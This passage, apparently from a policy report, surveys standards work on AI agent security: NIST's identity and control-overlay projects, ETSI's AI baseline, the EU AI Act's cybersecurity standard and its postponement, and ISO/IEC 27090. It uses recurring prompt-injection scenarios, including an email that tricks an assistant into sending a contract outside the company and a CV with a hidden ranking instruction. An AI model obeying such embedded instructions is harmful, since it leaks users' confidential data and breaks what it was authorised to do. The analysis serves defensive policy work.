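Standards are less developed for agents that visit other companies' websites. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition told NIST that existing bot-detection systems are designed to block automation and cannot recognise an agent that a customer has authorised. The IETF is working on ways to identify such agents in an effort called Web Bot Auth. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

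### NIST's identity project

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples from commercial products. The concept paper came out on 5 February 2026 and was open for comment until 2 April. It proposes applying existing standards rather than writing new ones, and lists OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, the Model Context Protocol, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control. SCIM creates and removes accounts across many systems and could do the same for agents. Next Generation Access Control can change permissions in response to events.

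Booth and colleagues limited the project to agents inside an organisation, which can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Possible examples include agents that help staff with everyday work, respond to security problems, or write and release software. The project would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. This narrower scope makes the project more likely to produce something useful soon, but the company's file service will still have no NIST guidance for an unknown customer's agent.

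Most of the paper is questions. Booth and colleagues asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle an agent acting on somebody's behalf. They also asked how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. An administrator can work out a payroll program's permissions by listing what it does, but the email assistant may need the contracts folder on Monday and the travel budget on Tuesday.

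The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Many of the published replies come from companies with products to sell. 1Password, which sells password management software, argued in *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) that agent identity is a set of separate problems, including identification, enrolment and authentication. Several companies also raised identity in the wider consultation, where replies agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

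NIST drew on the comments for its August post, which deals mainly with old mistakes. Besides sharing passwords, companies leave long-lived keys in configuration files, give agents far more access than they need, and run them on employees' computers with all of those employees' permissions. Fisher and Galluzzo stress that short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a named service are available today, so the lack of a standard can't explain why companies don't use them. A commenter from Atsign, which offers its own identity system, wrote that each bad practice was "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon".

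The promised follow-up to that post, on principles for durable agent designs, appeared on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Developers can use design tenets as goals, but nobody certifies products against a blog post. NIST's formal guidelines on protecting tokens, which the February paper listed among the documents the project would apply, are further along. NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. The guidelines cover tokens in general, so NIST could write them without agreement on what an agent is.

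In November the demonstration was still only planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as soliciting comments. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The centre had published a summary of the replies and an online resource hub, and replaced the fixed comment period with rolling review. The project's main product will be a practice guide with worked examples, not a formal standard. Nine months after the concept paper, the most mature area of agent security had produced advice and a final document about tokens, but no formal requirement written for agents.

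Buyers would benefit from a standard for agent identity. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Agencies that go ahead without one will each have to make their own arrangements, which a later standard may require them to change.

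### A valid token in the hands of a deceived agent

Suppose the company has set up identity and authorisation correctly. The assistant has its own identity, its token is fresh and bound to a key, and the user has allowed it to read and send contracts. A stranger then uses an email to get the assistant to send the newest contract to an outside address. The file service checks the token, which is valid, and releases the file. The log correctly records that the assistant acted on the user's authority.

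Better authentication can't prevent this, because the assistant is what it claims to be. Several readers made this point in comments on NIST's August post. One wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies, argued that a system needs to check separately whether an agent has authority for a particular consequential action, and should refuse the action if it can't establish this.

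Limiting what the assistant can reach still helps. If the token covers one folder, the stranger can't get files from any other, and if it expires at 9:15, the assistant has no access when an email arrives at noon. A separate identity also lets the company shut down the deceived assistant without locking out the user, and helps investigators find out what it sent. An assessor can test all of this, just as they can test the permission check on file transfers.

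Preventing the transfer requires knowing where the address came from, which a token doesn't record. CaMeL tracks this by labelling each value with its source. Booth and colleagues included tracking data sources among the project's areas of interest and asked which controls limit the harm after a successful prompt injection. None of the six specifications they listed labels data this way. Next Generation Access Control comes closest, since a policy that responds to events could remove the assistant's permission to send files once it opens a stranger's email. This would implement the rule that David C repeated, and would hinder legitimate work in the same way.

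The usual alternative is to ask the user to approve each transfer, but this causes the same approval fatigue as CaMeL's requests. NIST compares this fatigue to attacks in which a criminal floods someone's phone with sign-in requests until they accept one. It mentions "flight plans" as a possible improvement, in which the user approves a set of intended actions instead of each request for access. Flight plans suit invoices and other predictable jobs, as CaMeL does.

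### Rival designs and the companies behind them

Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be tied to hardware, software or an organisation. The answer will affect which companies' products fit the eventual guidance. Cisco calls for credentials tied to hardware in *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article it sponsored in VentureBeat. These credentials are hard to copy, but an agent that moves between rented machines needs new ones each time.

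The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) ties each agent's short-lived identity to evidence such as the signature of its current code and model. Other systems check this identity before every critical operation. These checks would detect an assistant that somebody had tampered with, but not one that a stranger's email had deceived, because the email changes neither the code nor the model. A customer whose assistant uses a model on another company's servers would also have to trust that company to report which model is running.

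The Cloud Security Alliance published a design in which a service called a broker issues a separate credential for each task. The agent's software requests the permissions the task needs, and the broker checks the request against the maximum permissions allowed for the application. Because each credential covers only one task, a forgotten one has little value. But if the agent's software has already been deceived when it makes the request, it can get any permissions within that maximum.

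Other designs are for agents with no prior relationship. In its reply to NIST, the domain name seller GoDaddy proposed an Agent Name Service based on domain names. In *Re*, a reply about agents on open social networks, astral100 wanted identities that an agent can move between providers, since such networks have no central body to issue them. SpruceID, which builds software for digital credentials that the holder can present to anyone, criticises OAuth in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) for relying on flows that need human approval for every interaction. That overstates the problem, since OAuth can renew access without asking the user again and has a separate method for programs that act without a user. SpruceID's case is stronger where the two sides share no authorisation server.

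These designs partly address different problems, so a company may need more than one. *Agent Identity*, by the developer shuji-bonji, gives the example of Claude Code, a programming agent that uses a person's delegated authority for edits the person requests and a service-type identity when it delegates to sub-agents on its own. A committee could therefore avoid choosing one design by specifying what a token must contain and how a service verifies it, and letting companies choose who issues it, as OAuth does.

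But someone still has to issue the identities, and the issuer gains a strong position. Every service that accepts an agent has to be set up to trust the agent's issuer, so switching issuers means reconfiguring every service. The issuer may also hold the record of which agents accessed what. According to Cisco's article, many companies can expect to have several times as many non-human identities as employees, so charging for each identity would be very lucrative for the issuer. The Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) listed 16 products in November, 14 of them commercial.

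The identity company Okta, Amazon's cloud business and the security company CrowdStrike have already formed an alliance to combine their identity information and controls in one architecture, according to a September report, *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* (Anthony, 2026). This could give customers a working system long before a committee agrees on a standard, and every later standard could then have to accommodate that system.

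The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients to take part early in NIST's work on agents because NIST's documents, though not binding, often influence purchasing rules and regulators' expectations. The NCCoE will build its demonstration from commercial products. It says that including a product does not mean endorsing it, but the designs it includes will get a public trial and detailed installation instructions, which their competitors will have to produce themselves.

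## NIST's attempt to write controls for agents

NIST's identity demonstration will produce a voluntary practice guide. A separate NIST project aims to produce controls for agents that an assessor can check. NIST proposed the project in August 2025, and almost sixteen months later it had published no draft of the controls for agents. NIST already had a catalogue of controls for nearly any information system, so it had to work out what those controls require of an agent rather than invent new security principles.

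### How an overlay adapts the catalogue

The catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, groups its controls into 20 families, such as access control and incident response. US federal agencies have to use it, and many of their suppliers do too. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for the access control family's requirement for least privilege. Many controls have optional enhancements, which add stricter or more specific requirements. Many also contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to review permissions.

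Rather than apply the whole catalogue, an organisation starts with a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for systems where a breach would cause low, moderate or high harm, and then adds, removes and adjusts controls. AC-6, the control for least privilege, is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. An agency that rated an email assistant as low-impact could therefore leave it out.

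An overlay makes these adjustments once for a whole type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls, control enhancements, and supplemental guidance". An overlay for agents could include AC-6 regardless of the agent's rating, fill in some of the blanks, and explain how the control applies to a program that chooses its own actions. NIST can also publish an overlay without revising the catalogue.

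### One outline in sixteen months

NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). The concept paper of 14 August 2025 proposed five overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. The email assistant could fall under three of these as its developer adds features. It is a generative assistant while it only summarises messages, a single agent once it can send files, and part of a multi-agent system when it has a sub-agent search for a contract.

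On 8 January 2026, NIST posted an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay for a workshop the following week. Predictive AI makes estimates, such as how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, and a person or another program decides what to do with them. NIST may have started with predictive AI because it raises fewer hard questions than an agent, which can choose among tools and follow instructions in emails.

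In early December, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the outline as its only draft. NIST had not posted even an outline of the single-agent or multi-agent overlay, and the predictive overlay had not reached its first full public draft. The work may be further along than the page shows, since NIST's staff also discuss the overlays with volunteers on Slack, but buyers can't put those discussions into a contract.

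On 20 October, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with an executive order of 29 September. The order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left earlier documents as they were and kept the same five overlays, so the order didn't change the project's scope.

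### Least privilege for the email assistant

AC-6 requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The email assistant is a program acting for a user, so the control already covers it as written. An overlay would have to turn that principle into specific requirements like these:

| Possible requirement | How an assessor could check it | What remains unsettled |
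|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't open files its user can't open | Ask it for a forbidden file | Very little |
| It has only the tools its job needs | Compare its tools with a written job description | How broad the job description may be |
| A log records every file it sends outside the company | Send a file and read the log | How to record why the assistant sent it |
| Someone reviews its permissions every three months | Read the review records | Whether that is often enough for an agent that keeps changing |
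| Its permissions cover only the user's current request | Make a request, then try actions outside it | How to derive the permissions from an ordinary sentence |
| It can't send files after reading a stranger's email | Send a test email, then request a transfer | Whether stored summaries count, and how much legitimate work the rule blocks |

The requirement about forbidden files is the easiest to check. An enhancement to AC-6 bars chosen software from running with more privileges than its user, so an assistant on a shared service account with access to everybody's files would fail. The assessor needs only a test account and a file that the account may not open. If the assistant has only its user's privileges, the file service refuses the request regardless of which model the assistant uses or what instructions it has read in an email.

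An AC-6 enhancement requires logs of privileged functions, which usually means actions such as creating accounts or changing security settings. Emailing a contract is routine for an employee, so a company could reasonably not log it. Without new research, an overlay could add a sentence or two classifying the sending of files outside the company as a privileged function whenever an agent does it.

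The hardest word to apply in AC-6 is "need", because what an assistant needs depends on how the company describes its job. Almost any tool seems necessary to "help with correspondence", but an assistant that only has to "summarise incoming email" shouldn't be able to send anything. Two assessors could therefore both be correct in approving very different permissions for the same product.

An overlay could make it easier to measure which permissions an agent needs by looking at which ones it uses. Suppose the assistant can reach 40 folders, and its logs show that it opened only three of them in the past quarter. The company could remove access to the other 37 and restore a folder when the user asks for it. An assessor could then check, for example, the share of permissions that had gone unused for 90 days. This measure is imperfect, because the assistant may need the tax folder only once a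 year. It would also count a folder as used if a stranger used the assistant to steal files from it.

Limiting permissions to the current request would give much better protection, but it depends on unsettled research. The system has to translate a request like "send the newest contract to the client who asked for it" into permission to read one folder and send email to one address. If the assistant's model does this after reading the mailbox, a stranger's email can influence which permissions it grants. CaMeL avoids this only for requests it can plan in advance, and asking the user to approve each set of permissions brings back approval fatigue.

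NIST made a similar distinction in its January request for information, which lists least privilege among the established practices that organisations have begun to apply to agents. The request describes agent design patterns and instruction hierarchies, in which models are trained to rank instructions by source, as novel approaches. An overlay could soon include the established part of AC-6, the least-privilege control.

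### What NIST asked and what it heard

NIST published the request on the same day as the predictive outline. CAISI, its centre for AI standards, limited the request to risks from the model inside an agent and excluded ordinary software flaws. The request described three kinds of risk. An attacker may manipulate the model through data, as in prompt injection. Someone may have put a backdoor into the model. A model that nobody has tampered with may still do harm, for example by following its instructions literally in a way the user never wanted. Least privilege limits the damage in all three cases, because the file service blocks forbidden file access whatever caused the attempt.

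CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time, but did not mark two others that matter a great deal for the overlays. One asked how much a control's effectiveness varies with the model, the scaffolding and the tools. The other asked which threats are unique to systems with several agents. Without an answer to the first, NIST can't tell which controls in a single-agent overlay will still work if the model changes. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Lockheed Martin and Cognition AI addressed the first question anyway, and OpenAI and Perplexity addressed the second.

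On 17 February, before comments closed, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a wider programme. NIST would help industry develop standards for agents and promote US leadership in international standards bodies. It would also support open-source protocols (the Model Context Protocol is one) and fund or conduct research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead" and, from April, listening sessions on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI.

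The initiative gives companies the main role in writing standards. NIST depends on them for much of the technical knowledge, and a standard that developers helped write is more likely to appear in products. But this also lets companies influence how quickly standards are written. The overlays are an exception, because NIST owns the catalogue and can issue them without waiting for an industry committee to agree.

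Riggs and colleagues published NIST's summary of the responses in May, as report AI 800-5. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that cybersecurity principles need adapting, and that security concerns hold back adoption. They asked the government to provide implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and promote standards. The guidance they wanted is roughly what NIST had proposed nine months earlier with its overlays, which it describes as "implementation-focused".

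The centre that ran the request has changed its name twice. In June 2025, the Secretary of Commerce re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's list of the centre's news. After the executive order of 29 September 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name was on NIST's voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) by 16 October.

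The second renaming barely changed the centre's remit. According to SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, the duties announced in 2025 began with developing security guidelines, helping industry write voluntary standards and making voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current page, begins with the same duties in nearly the same words. The 2025 version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in the standards work, while the current one refers only to "NIST staff". The centre could not impose requirements on developers under either version, so the renaming can't account for the missing controls.

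### What companies want from NIST

Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive filings. The positions differ most in how much they would let NIST specify.

| Position | Some of the organisations behind it | What it could mean for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Extend existing frameworks | Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi | An agent overlay for AC-6 and related controls |
| Add an enforcement layer outside the model | Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike | Ordinary software approves or blocks each file transfer |
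| Specify engineering measures or thresholds | Cognition AI, Princeton researchers | A separate virtual machine, or a maximum failure rate |
| Keep guidance voluntary and non-prescriptive | BSA, TechNet, Consumer Technology Association | The company decides how to limit transfers |

The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks by adding overlays or profiles for agents to documents that security teams already use, including SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework. Companies would then not need a second compliance programme for their agents. Companies with opposing views on regulation can support this approach, since an overlay can be strict or loose. The Information Technology Industry Council and USTelecom, two trade associations, asked NIST to extend its frameworks and to keep the result voluntary.

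Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't suit an authorised agent that causes harm. If an assistant is tricked into sending a contract but uses a valid token, for example, there has been no break-in. The October incident practices introduced a definition for agents that exceed their limits, but it excludes actions directed by an attacker, and therefore prompt injection.

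The companies that want an enforcement layer argue that defences inside the model are weak. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations, cited adaptive attacks that beat such defences more than 90% of the time, in line with the results of Nasr and colleagues. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and others therefore argued for at least one deterministic layer outside the model, meaning software that always gives the same answer to the same request.

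An assessor could easily confirm that such a layer exists. But both a list of approved addresses and CaMeL would satisfy the requirement, although they protect against very different attacks. A useful control would have to specify which actions the layer must check and what information it must use. If the layer checks only that a recipient is in the user's contacts, it will not stop an agent from following instructions in a stranger's email to send one client's contract to another client.

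Some filings were more specific. Cognition AI, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued for running agents in virtual machines instead of containers. Containers on one computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let an agent escape from its container and reach everything else on the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel. An assessor can check in a few minutes which of the two a company uses. Using a virtual machine is important for a programming agent that runs unfamiliar code, but it does much less to protect the email assistant, which can leak a contract through the tool it is supposed to use.

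Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, far above what they found in current agents. An assistant that handles 50 requests each working day would fail about once a month at 99.9% reliability and about once in eight years at 99.999%.

Verifying thresholds like these takes a very large number of tests. If failures are independent, an assessor who wants at most a 5% chance of passing an agent that fails with probability *p* on each request needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure. That is about 3,000 tests for 99.9% reliability and 300,000 for 99.999%, which is more than all the attempts in Gray Swan's competition. The result would also apply only to requests like those tested. Attackers look for requests that make the agent fail, so a reliability figure is weak evidence of security.

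The trade associations' preference for voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance has a technical justification as well as a commercial one. BSA's members sell many kinds of agents, and a rule that suits an email assistant may make no sense for an agent that manages a warehouse. But guidance that leaves every choice to the company gives an assessor nothing to check. Under AC-6, for example, the company would decide what access its assistant needs and then assess itself against that decision.

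Filers also asked for things that controls need in order to work. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one that assigns standard numbers to ordinary software flaws. Partnership on AI, Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that standards for logging what agents do are underdeveloped. This affects even the simplest parts of AC-6. An assessor can check that a log exists, but two products may record the same transfer so differently that nobody can compare the records.

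### A common vocabulary for attacks

In November NIST published a draft that deals with part of this groundwork. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems and defines the terms for them. The draft, numbered SP 2400-102, continues a series that NIST previously called AI 100-2. The 2025 edition already covered prompt injection and the security of agents. The new one concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them, according to a NIST bulletin (2026). Comments close on 18 December.

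The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A drafter could use these categories to specify an attacker for a test of the email assistant, so that two laboratories would at least be testing against the same one. For example, the attacker might want a confidential file, know which model the assistant runs on, and be able to send the user messages but not see the assistant's replies.

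That would remove one reason why measured attack success rates differ so much. Laboratories would still need to agree on the number of attempts and the attackers' skill level, which can't be settled by a vocabulary.

NIST has been open about the weakness of the available defences. It describes the 2025 edition as discussing potential mitigations and the limitations of some existing ones. The new draft describes methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, wording that allows that some attacks may succeed. But a taxonomy can't show how a mitigation performs in real use, so it gives a drafter little basis for requiring one.

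NIST intends the taxonomy to inform later standards and practice guides, so the overlays could use its terms. But the overlay project began fifteen months before the draft taxonomy appeared, and the draft may change after the comment period.

### Standardise now or wait

An early standard could lock in a poor design. Suppose NIST had issued an overlay in 2025 that required the user to approve every file an agent sends. Companies would have built approval windows, auditors would have learned to look for them, and users would have got used to approving files without checking them. Replacing the rule later would mean changing products, contracts and training as well as the text. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper on the Model Context Protocol needed revision within six months, but companies had not had to certify their products against it.

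Supporters of early action can reply that an overlay can require an outcome, such as the assistant never opening files its user can't open, instead of prescribing approval windows. That requirement will still make sense when the method of enforcing it changes. Organisations can also adjust an overlay to their own systems, and NIST can revise it. This reply works well for the established parts of least privilege, but an overlay that demands resistance to prompt injection would require a test that stays valid against new attacks, which nobody has.

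Waiting for a finished set of protections may also be futile. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. If protections will always need updating, that is no reason to postpone a standard. But it also makes a certificate from a single audit less valuable, so an overlay would have to include regular checks, which make compliance more expensive.

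The expense matters most to small firms. If an assessment costs $50,000, a company with 500 customers has to recover $100 from each, while a company with 500,000 customers has to recover only ten cents. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that only ACT, a trade association for app developers, directly raised the effect on competition. ACT warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock out small developers. For example, requiring staff to watch an agent's activity around the clock would lock them out, while requiring a log would not.

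But the lack of a standard also burdens small firms. A new supplier may have to answer a different security questionnaire for each large customer, and a start-up can't rely on its reputation the way a well-known company partly can. One accepted set of controls could help small firms compete, if it was short and an assessment was cheap. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger for agents. NIST could ask small developers to try a draft overlay and record the hours they spend on it.

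A standard may also favour the company whose design it follows. Wallsten and Oh Lam consider agent identity the clearest example, because several companies are promoting their own systems as the foundation. Every other firm would have to build for whichever one NIST chose. They don't think any company could dominate the process at present, since the filers work on many different layers, from models to monitoring tools. Even so, a company could profit from a rule about its own layer without influencing the whole framework, and few of its customers will read the draft as closely as it does.

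Delaying a standard doesn't keep the market open either, because a design can become dominant without one, as the Model Context Protocol did. NIST may then have to choose between endorsing that design and asking companies to replace it. A public comment period at least gives competitors a chance to object before that happens.

The main argument for acting now is that organisations are already using agents. NIST's February announcement described agents that work on their own for hours, manage email and shop. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's main purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government buys AI for a service called USAi. Officials who buy an agent have to ask for some kind of protection, and without an overlay each agency has to work out for itself what least privilege means for that product.

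Those who prefer to wait can answer that agencies already have AC-6 and can apply it today. They can also argue that a weak baseline is worse than none if buyers trust it too much. An agency might see that an assistant complies with the overlay and give it access to files the agency would otherwise have withheld. Making the overlay voluntary wouldn't prevent this.

The risk of false confidence is a good reason to limit what an overlay covers, but a weak reason to publish nothing. Agencies left to apply AC-6 on their own can be just as overconfident about their own interpretations. For single agents, NIST could already write checkable requirements on file access, logging and permission reviews, and list prompt injection among the remaining risks. The case for waiting is much stronger for multi-agent systems, because Peters-Gill and colleagues showed only in October 2026 that individually secure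 agents can leak data together.

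## European standards and the AI Act's timetable

NIST owns its catalogue of controls and can publish an overlay without a committee vote. European standards bodies need the agreement of national members, and a standard that supports an EU law also needs the European Commission's approval. These extra steps may explain why Europe lacks agent controls, and two AI cybersecurity standards help test that explanation. ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, turned an existing specification into a European standard in about eight months. CEN and CENELEC, which cover most other fields, began a cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act in October 2024 and did not send out a draft for comment until May 2026.

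### ETSI's baseline

techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces ETSI's standard to the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. One definition in the finished standard still refers to "the voluntary Code".

ETSI (2025) announced the first version of the standard, technical specification TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025. The approval procedure for a full European standard ran from 8 September to 8 December, and ETSI published EN 304 223 that month. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

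The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Each principle contains provisions that use "shall" for a requirement or "should" for a recommendation. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but no provision mentions it, and the standard doesn't mention agents. Several provisions still apply to the email assistant.

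| Subject | Provision | What it leaves open for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Required: design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Which attacks, and how many may succeed |
| Permissions | Required: grant only what the system needs to function, and assess the risk | What the assistant needs |
| Human oversight | Recommended, but technical measures are required if the company relies on it to control a risk | Which actions a person should approve |
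| Logging | Required: log system and user actions | Whether to record why the assistant sent a file |
| Reading the logs | Recommended | Whether anyone looks at them |
| Security testing | Required before release | How many attempts the testers make, and how skilled they are |
| Retesting after a major update | Recommended | Whether access to a calendar counts as a major update |

The provision on permissions is close to NIST's AC-6 and has the same weakness, because the company decides what its assistant needs. Compliance with the provision on attacks is even harder to assess. ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack is broad enough to include a stranger's email. If "withstand" means that no attack succeeds, probably no email assistant complies, but if it means making a reasonable effort, almost any assistant with a filter does.

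The most useful provision for prompt injection may be a modest disclosure requirement. Developers who can't resolve a security threat must tell the companies that run the system, and those companies must tell their users. Prompt injection will probably remain such a threat, so users of an email assistant should get a warning that a stranger's email could manipulate it. An assessor can easily check for that warning.

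ETSI has also published a companion specification on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, so a company can have its assistant assessed against the standard. But ETSI moved quickly partly because the provisions are general. National bodies could approve the phrase "only provided as required for functionality" without agreeing on how to derive an agent's permissions from a request in everyday language.

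### What Article 15 requires

Following ETSI's standard is voluntary and doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards meant to create that presumption.

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of regulated products. An ordinary email assistant would not usually count as high-risk, but it normally would if a company adapted it to read job applications and rank the candidates. A candidate could then attack it by hiding an instruction in their CV to rank them first.

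Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The hidden instruction in the CV fits the description of an input designed to make the model err, but the article doesn't name prompt injection, set a success rate or prescribe a defence, which leaves the details to standards.

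### From request to citation

A harmonised standard goes through more stages than ETSI's baseline did. The European Commission issues a request, and a committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the text. National members then comment and vote in an enquiry, and a second, formal vote normally follows. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, a manufacturer that follows the cited standard automatically counts as complying with the corresponding law.

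The Commission first requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and replaced that request in 2025 with one that matched the final Act. The work belongs to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Two national records, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from Germany and ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026) from Serbia, give the dates for the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) give the dates for a second standard, on quality management.

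| Date | Cybersecurity standard | Quality management standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | Project begins | |
| 10 September 2025 | | Enquiry due to start |
| 30 October 2025 | | Enquiry starts, seven weeks late |
| 7 May 2026 | Enquiry starts | |
| 6 July 2026 | Enquiry due to end | |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the main high-risk duties | Original start of the main high-risk duties |
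| 19 October 2026 | | Commission announces citation in the Official Journal |

Neither standard was ready by 2 August 2026, when providers of high-risk systems were originally supposed to comply. The quality management standard had not been cited, and the cybersecurity standard's enquiry had ended less than four weeks earlier.

The quality management standard took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to the announcement of its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cybersecurity standard in late April 2027. The process could take longer because national members and the Commission's reviewers have more technical detail to dispute in security requirements.

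### The cybersecurity draft

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft sent out for enquiry, defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds instructions in data an AI system later processes. This definition covers the CV. However, the draft is structured around Article 15's list. Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each have separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, about eleven pages in all. Threats related to generative AI, including language models, have one undivided clause of about a page.

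The draft has more on testing, with clauses on choosing relevant attacks, what the attacker is assumed to know, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge matter because they can distinguish a test that uses old, public attacks from an adaptive one.

JTC 21 also allowed for immature techniques, writing in the draft that AI cybersecurity techniques "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. For example, the recruitment assistant's provider might reject CaMeL because it blocks too many ordinary tasks, and use a classifier instead. The assessor would then have to judge a written argument as well as a product, and two assessors could easily disagree about what was attainable.

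The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity because other standards cover it. But the most mature protections for agents, such as access controls and short-lived tokens, are largely conventional, so the standard concentrates on the part of agent security where the evidence is weakest. A provider may need several documents to cover one assistant, and attackers can exploit the connections between the parts that each document covers.

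### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators responded to the delays by changing the law. The European Commission proposed the change in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in listed uses such as recruitment. For systems covered by existing product-safety laws, it moved the deadline back a year, to 2 August 2028.

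Late standards were a main reason for the sixteen-month postponement, but not the only one. The regulation's preamble cites both the delayed availability of "standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the delay in setting up national authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also lists companies' access to standards among the reasons. Even if JTC 21 had finished on time, some countries would not have been ready to supervise the rules. The preamble does not specify how much of the postponement was due to each problem.

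A provider can comply with Article 15 without a harmonised standard by producing its own evidence. Legislators decided that this would be too expensive and uncertain for companies, so a private committee's timetable for writing a voluntary standard helped to delay the law.

The regulation also points to another way to comply. A high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. Some providers may therefore not need prEN 18282.

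A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the duties begin can also keep selling that type and model without additional certification, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption suits a medical device that stays the same for years better than an agent that gets new models and tools every few months.

### ISO/IEC 27090

International standards have been no faster. In 2022, a committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, began work on ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems. ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a practitioner's summary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each.

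ISO/IEC 27090 went through a formal procedure, but in practice it works like guidance. It describes threats, their consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate them, but does not give companies a list of requirements to meet. It also concentrates on deliberate attacks, so it would offer little on accidents, such as an assistant misreading its user's honest request and deleting the wrong folder.

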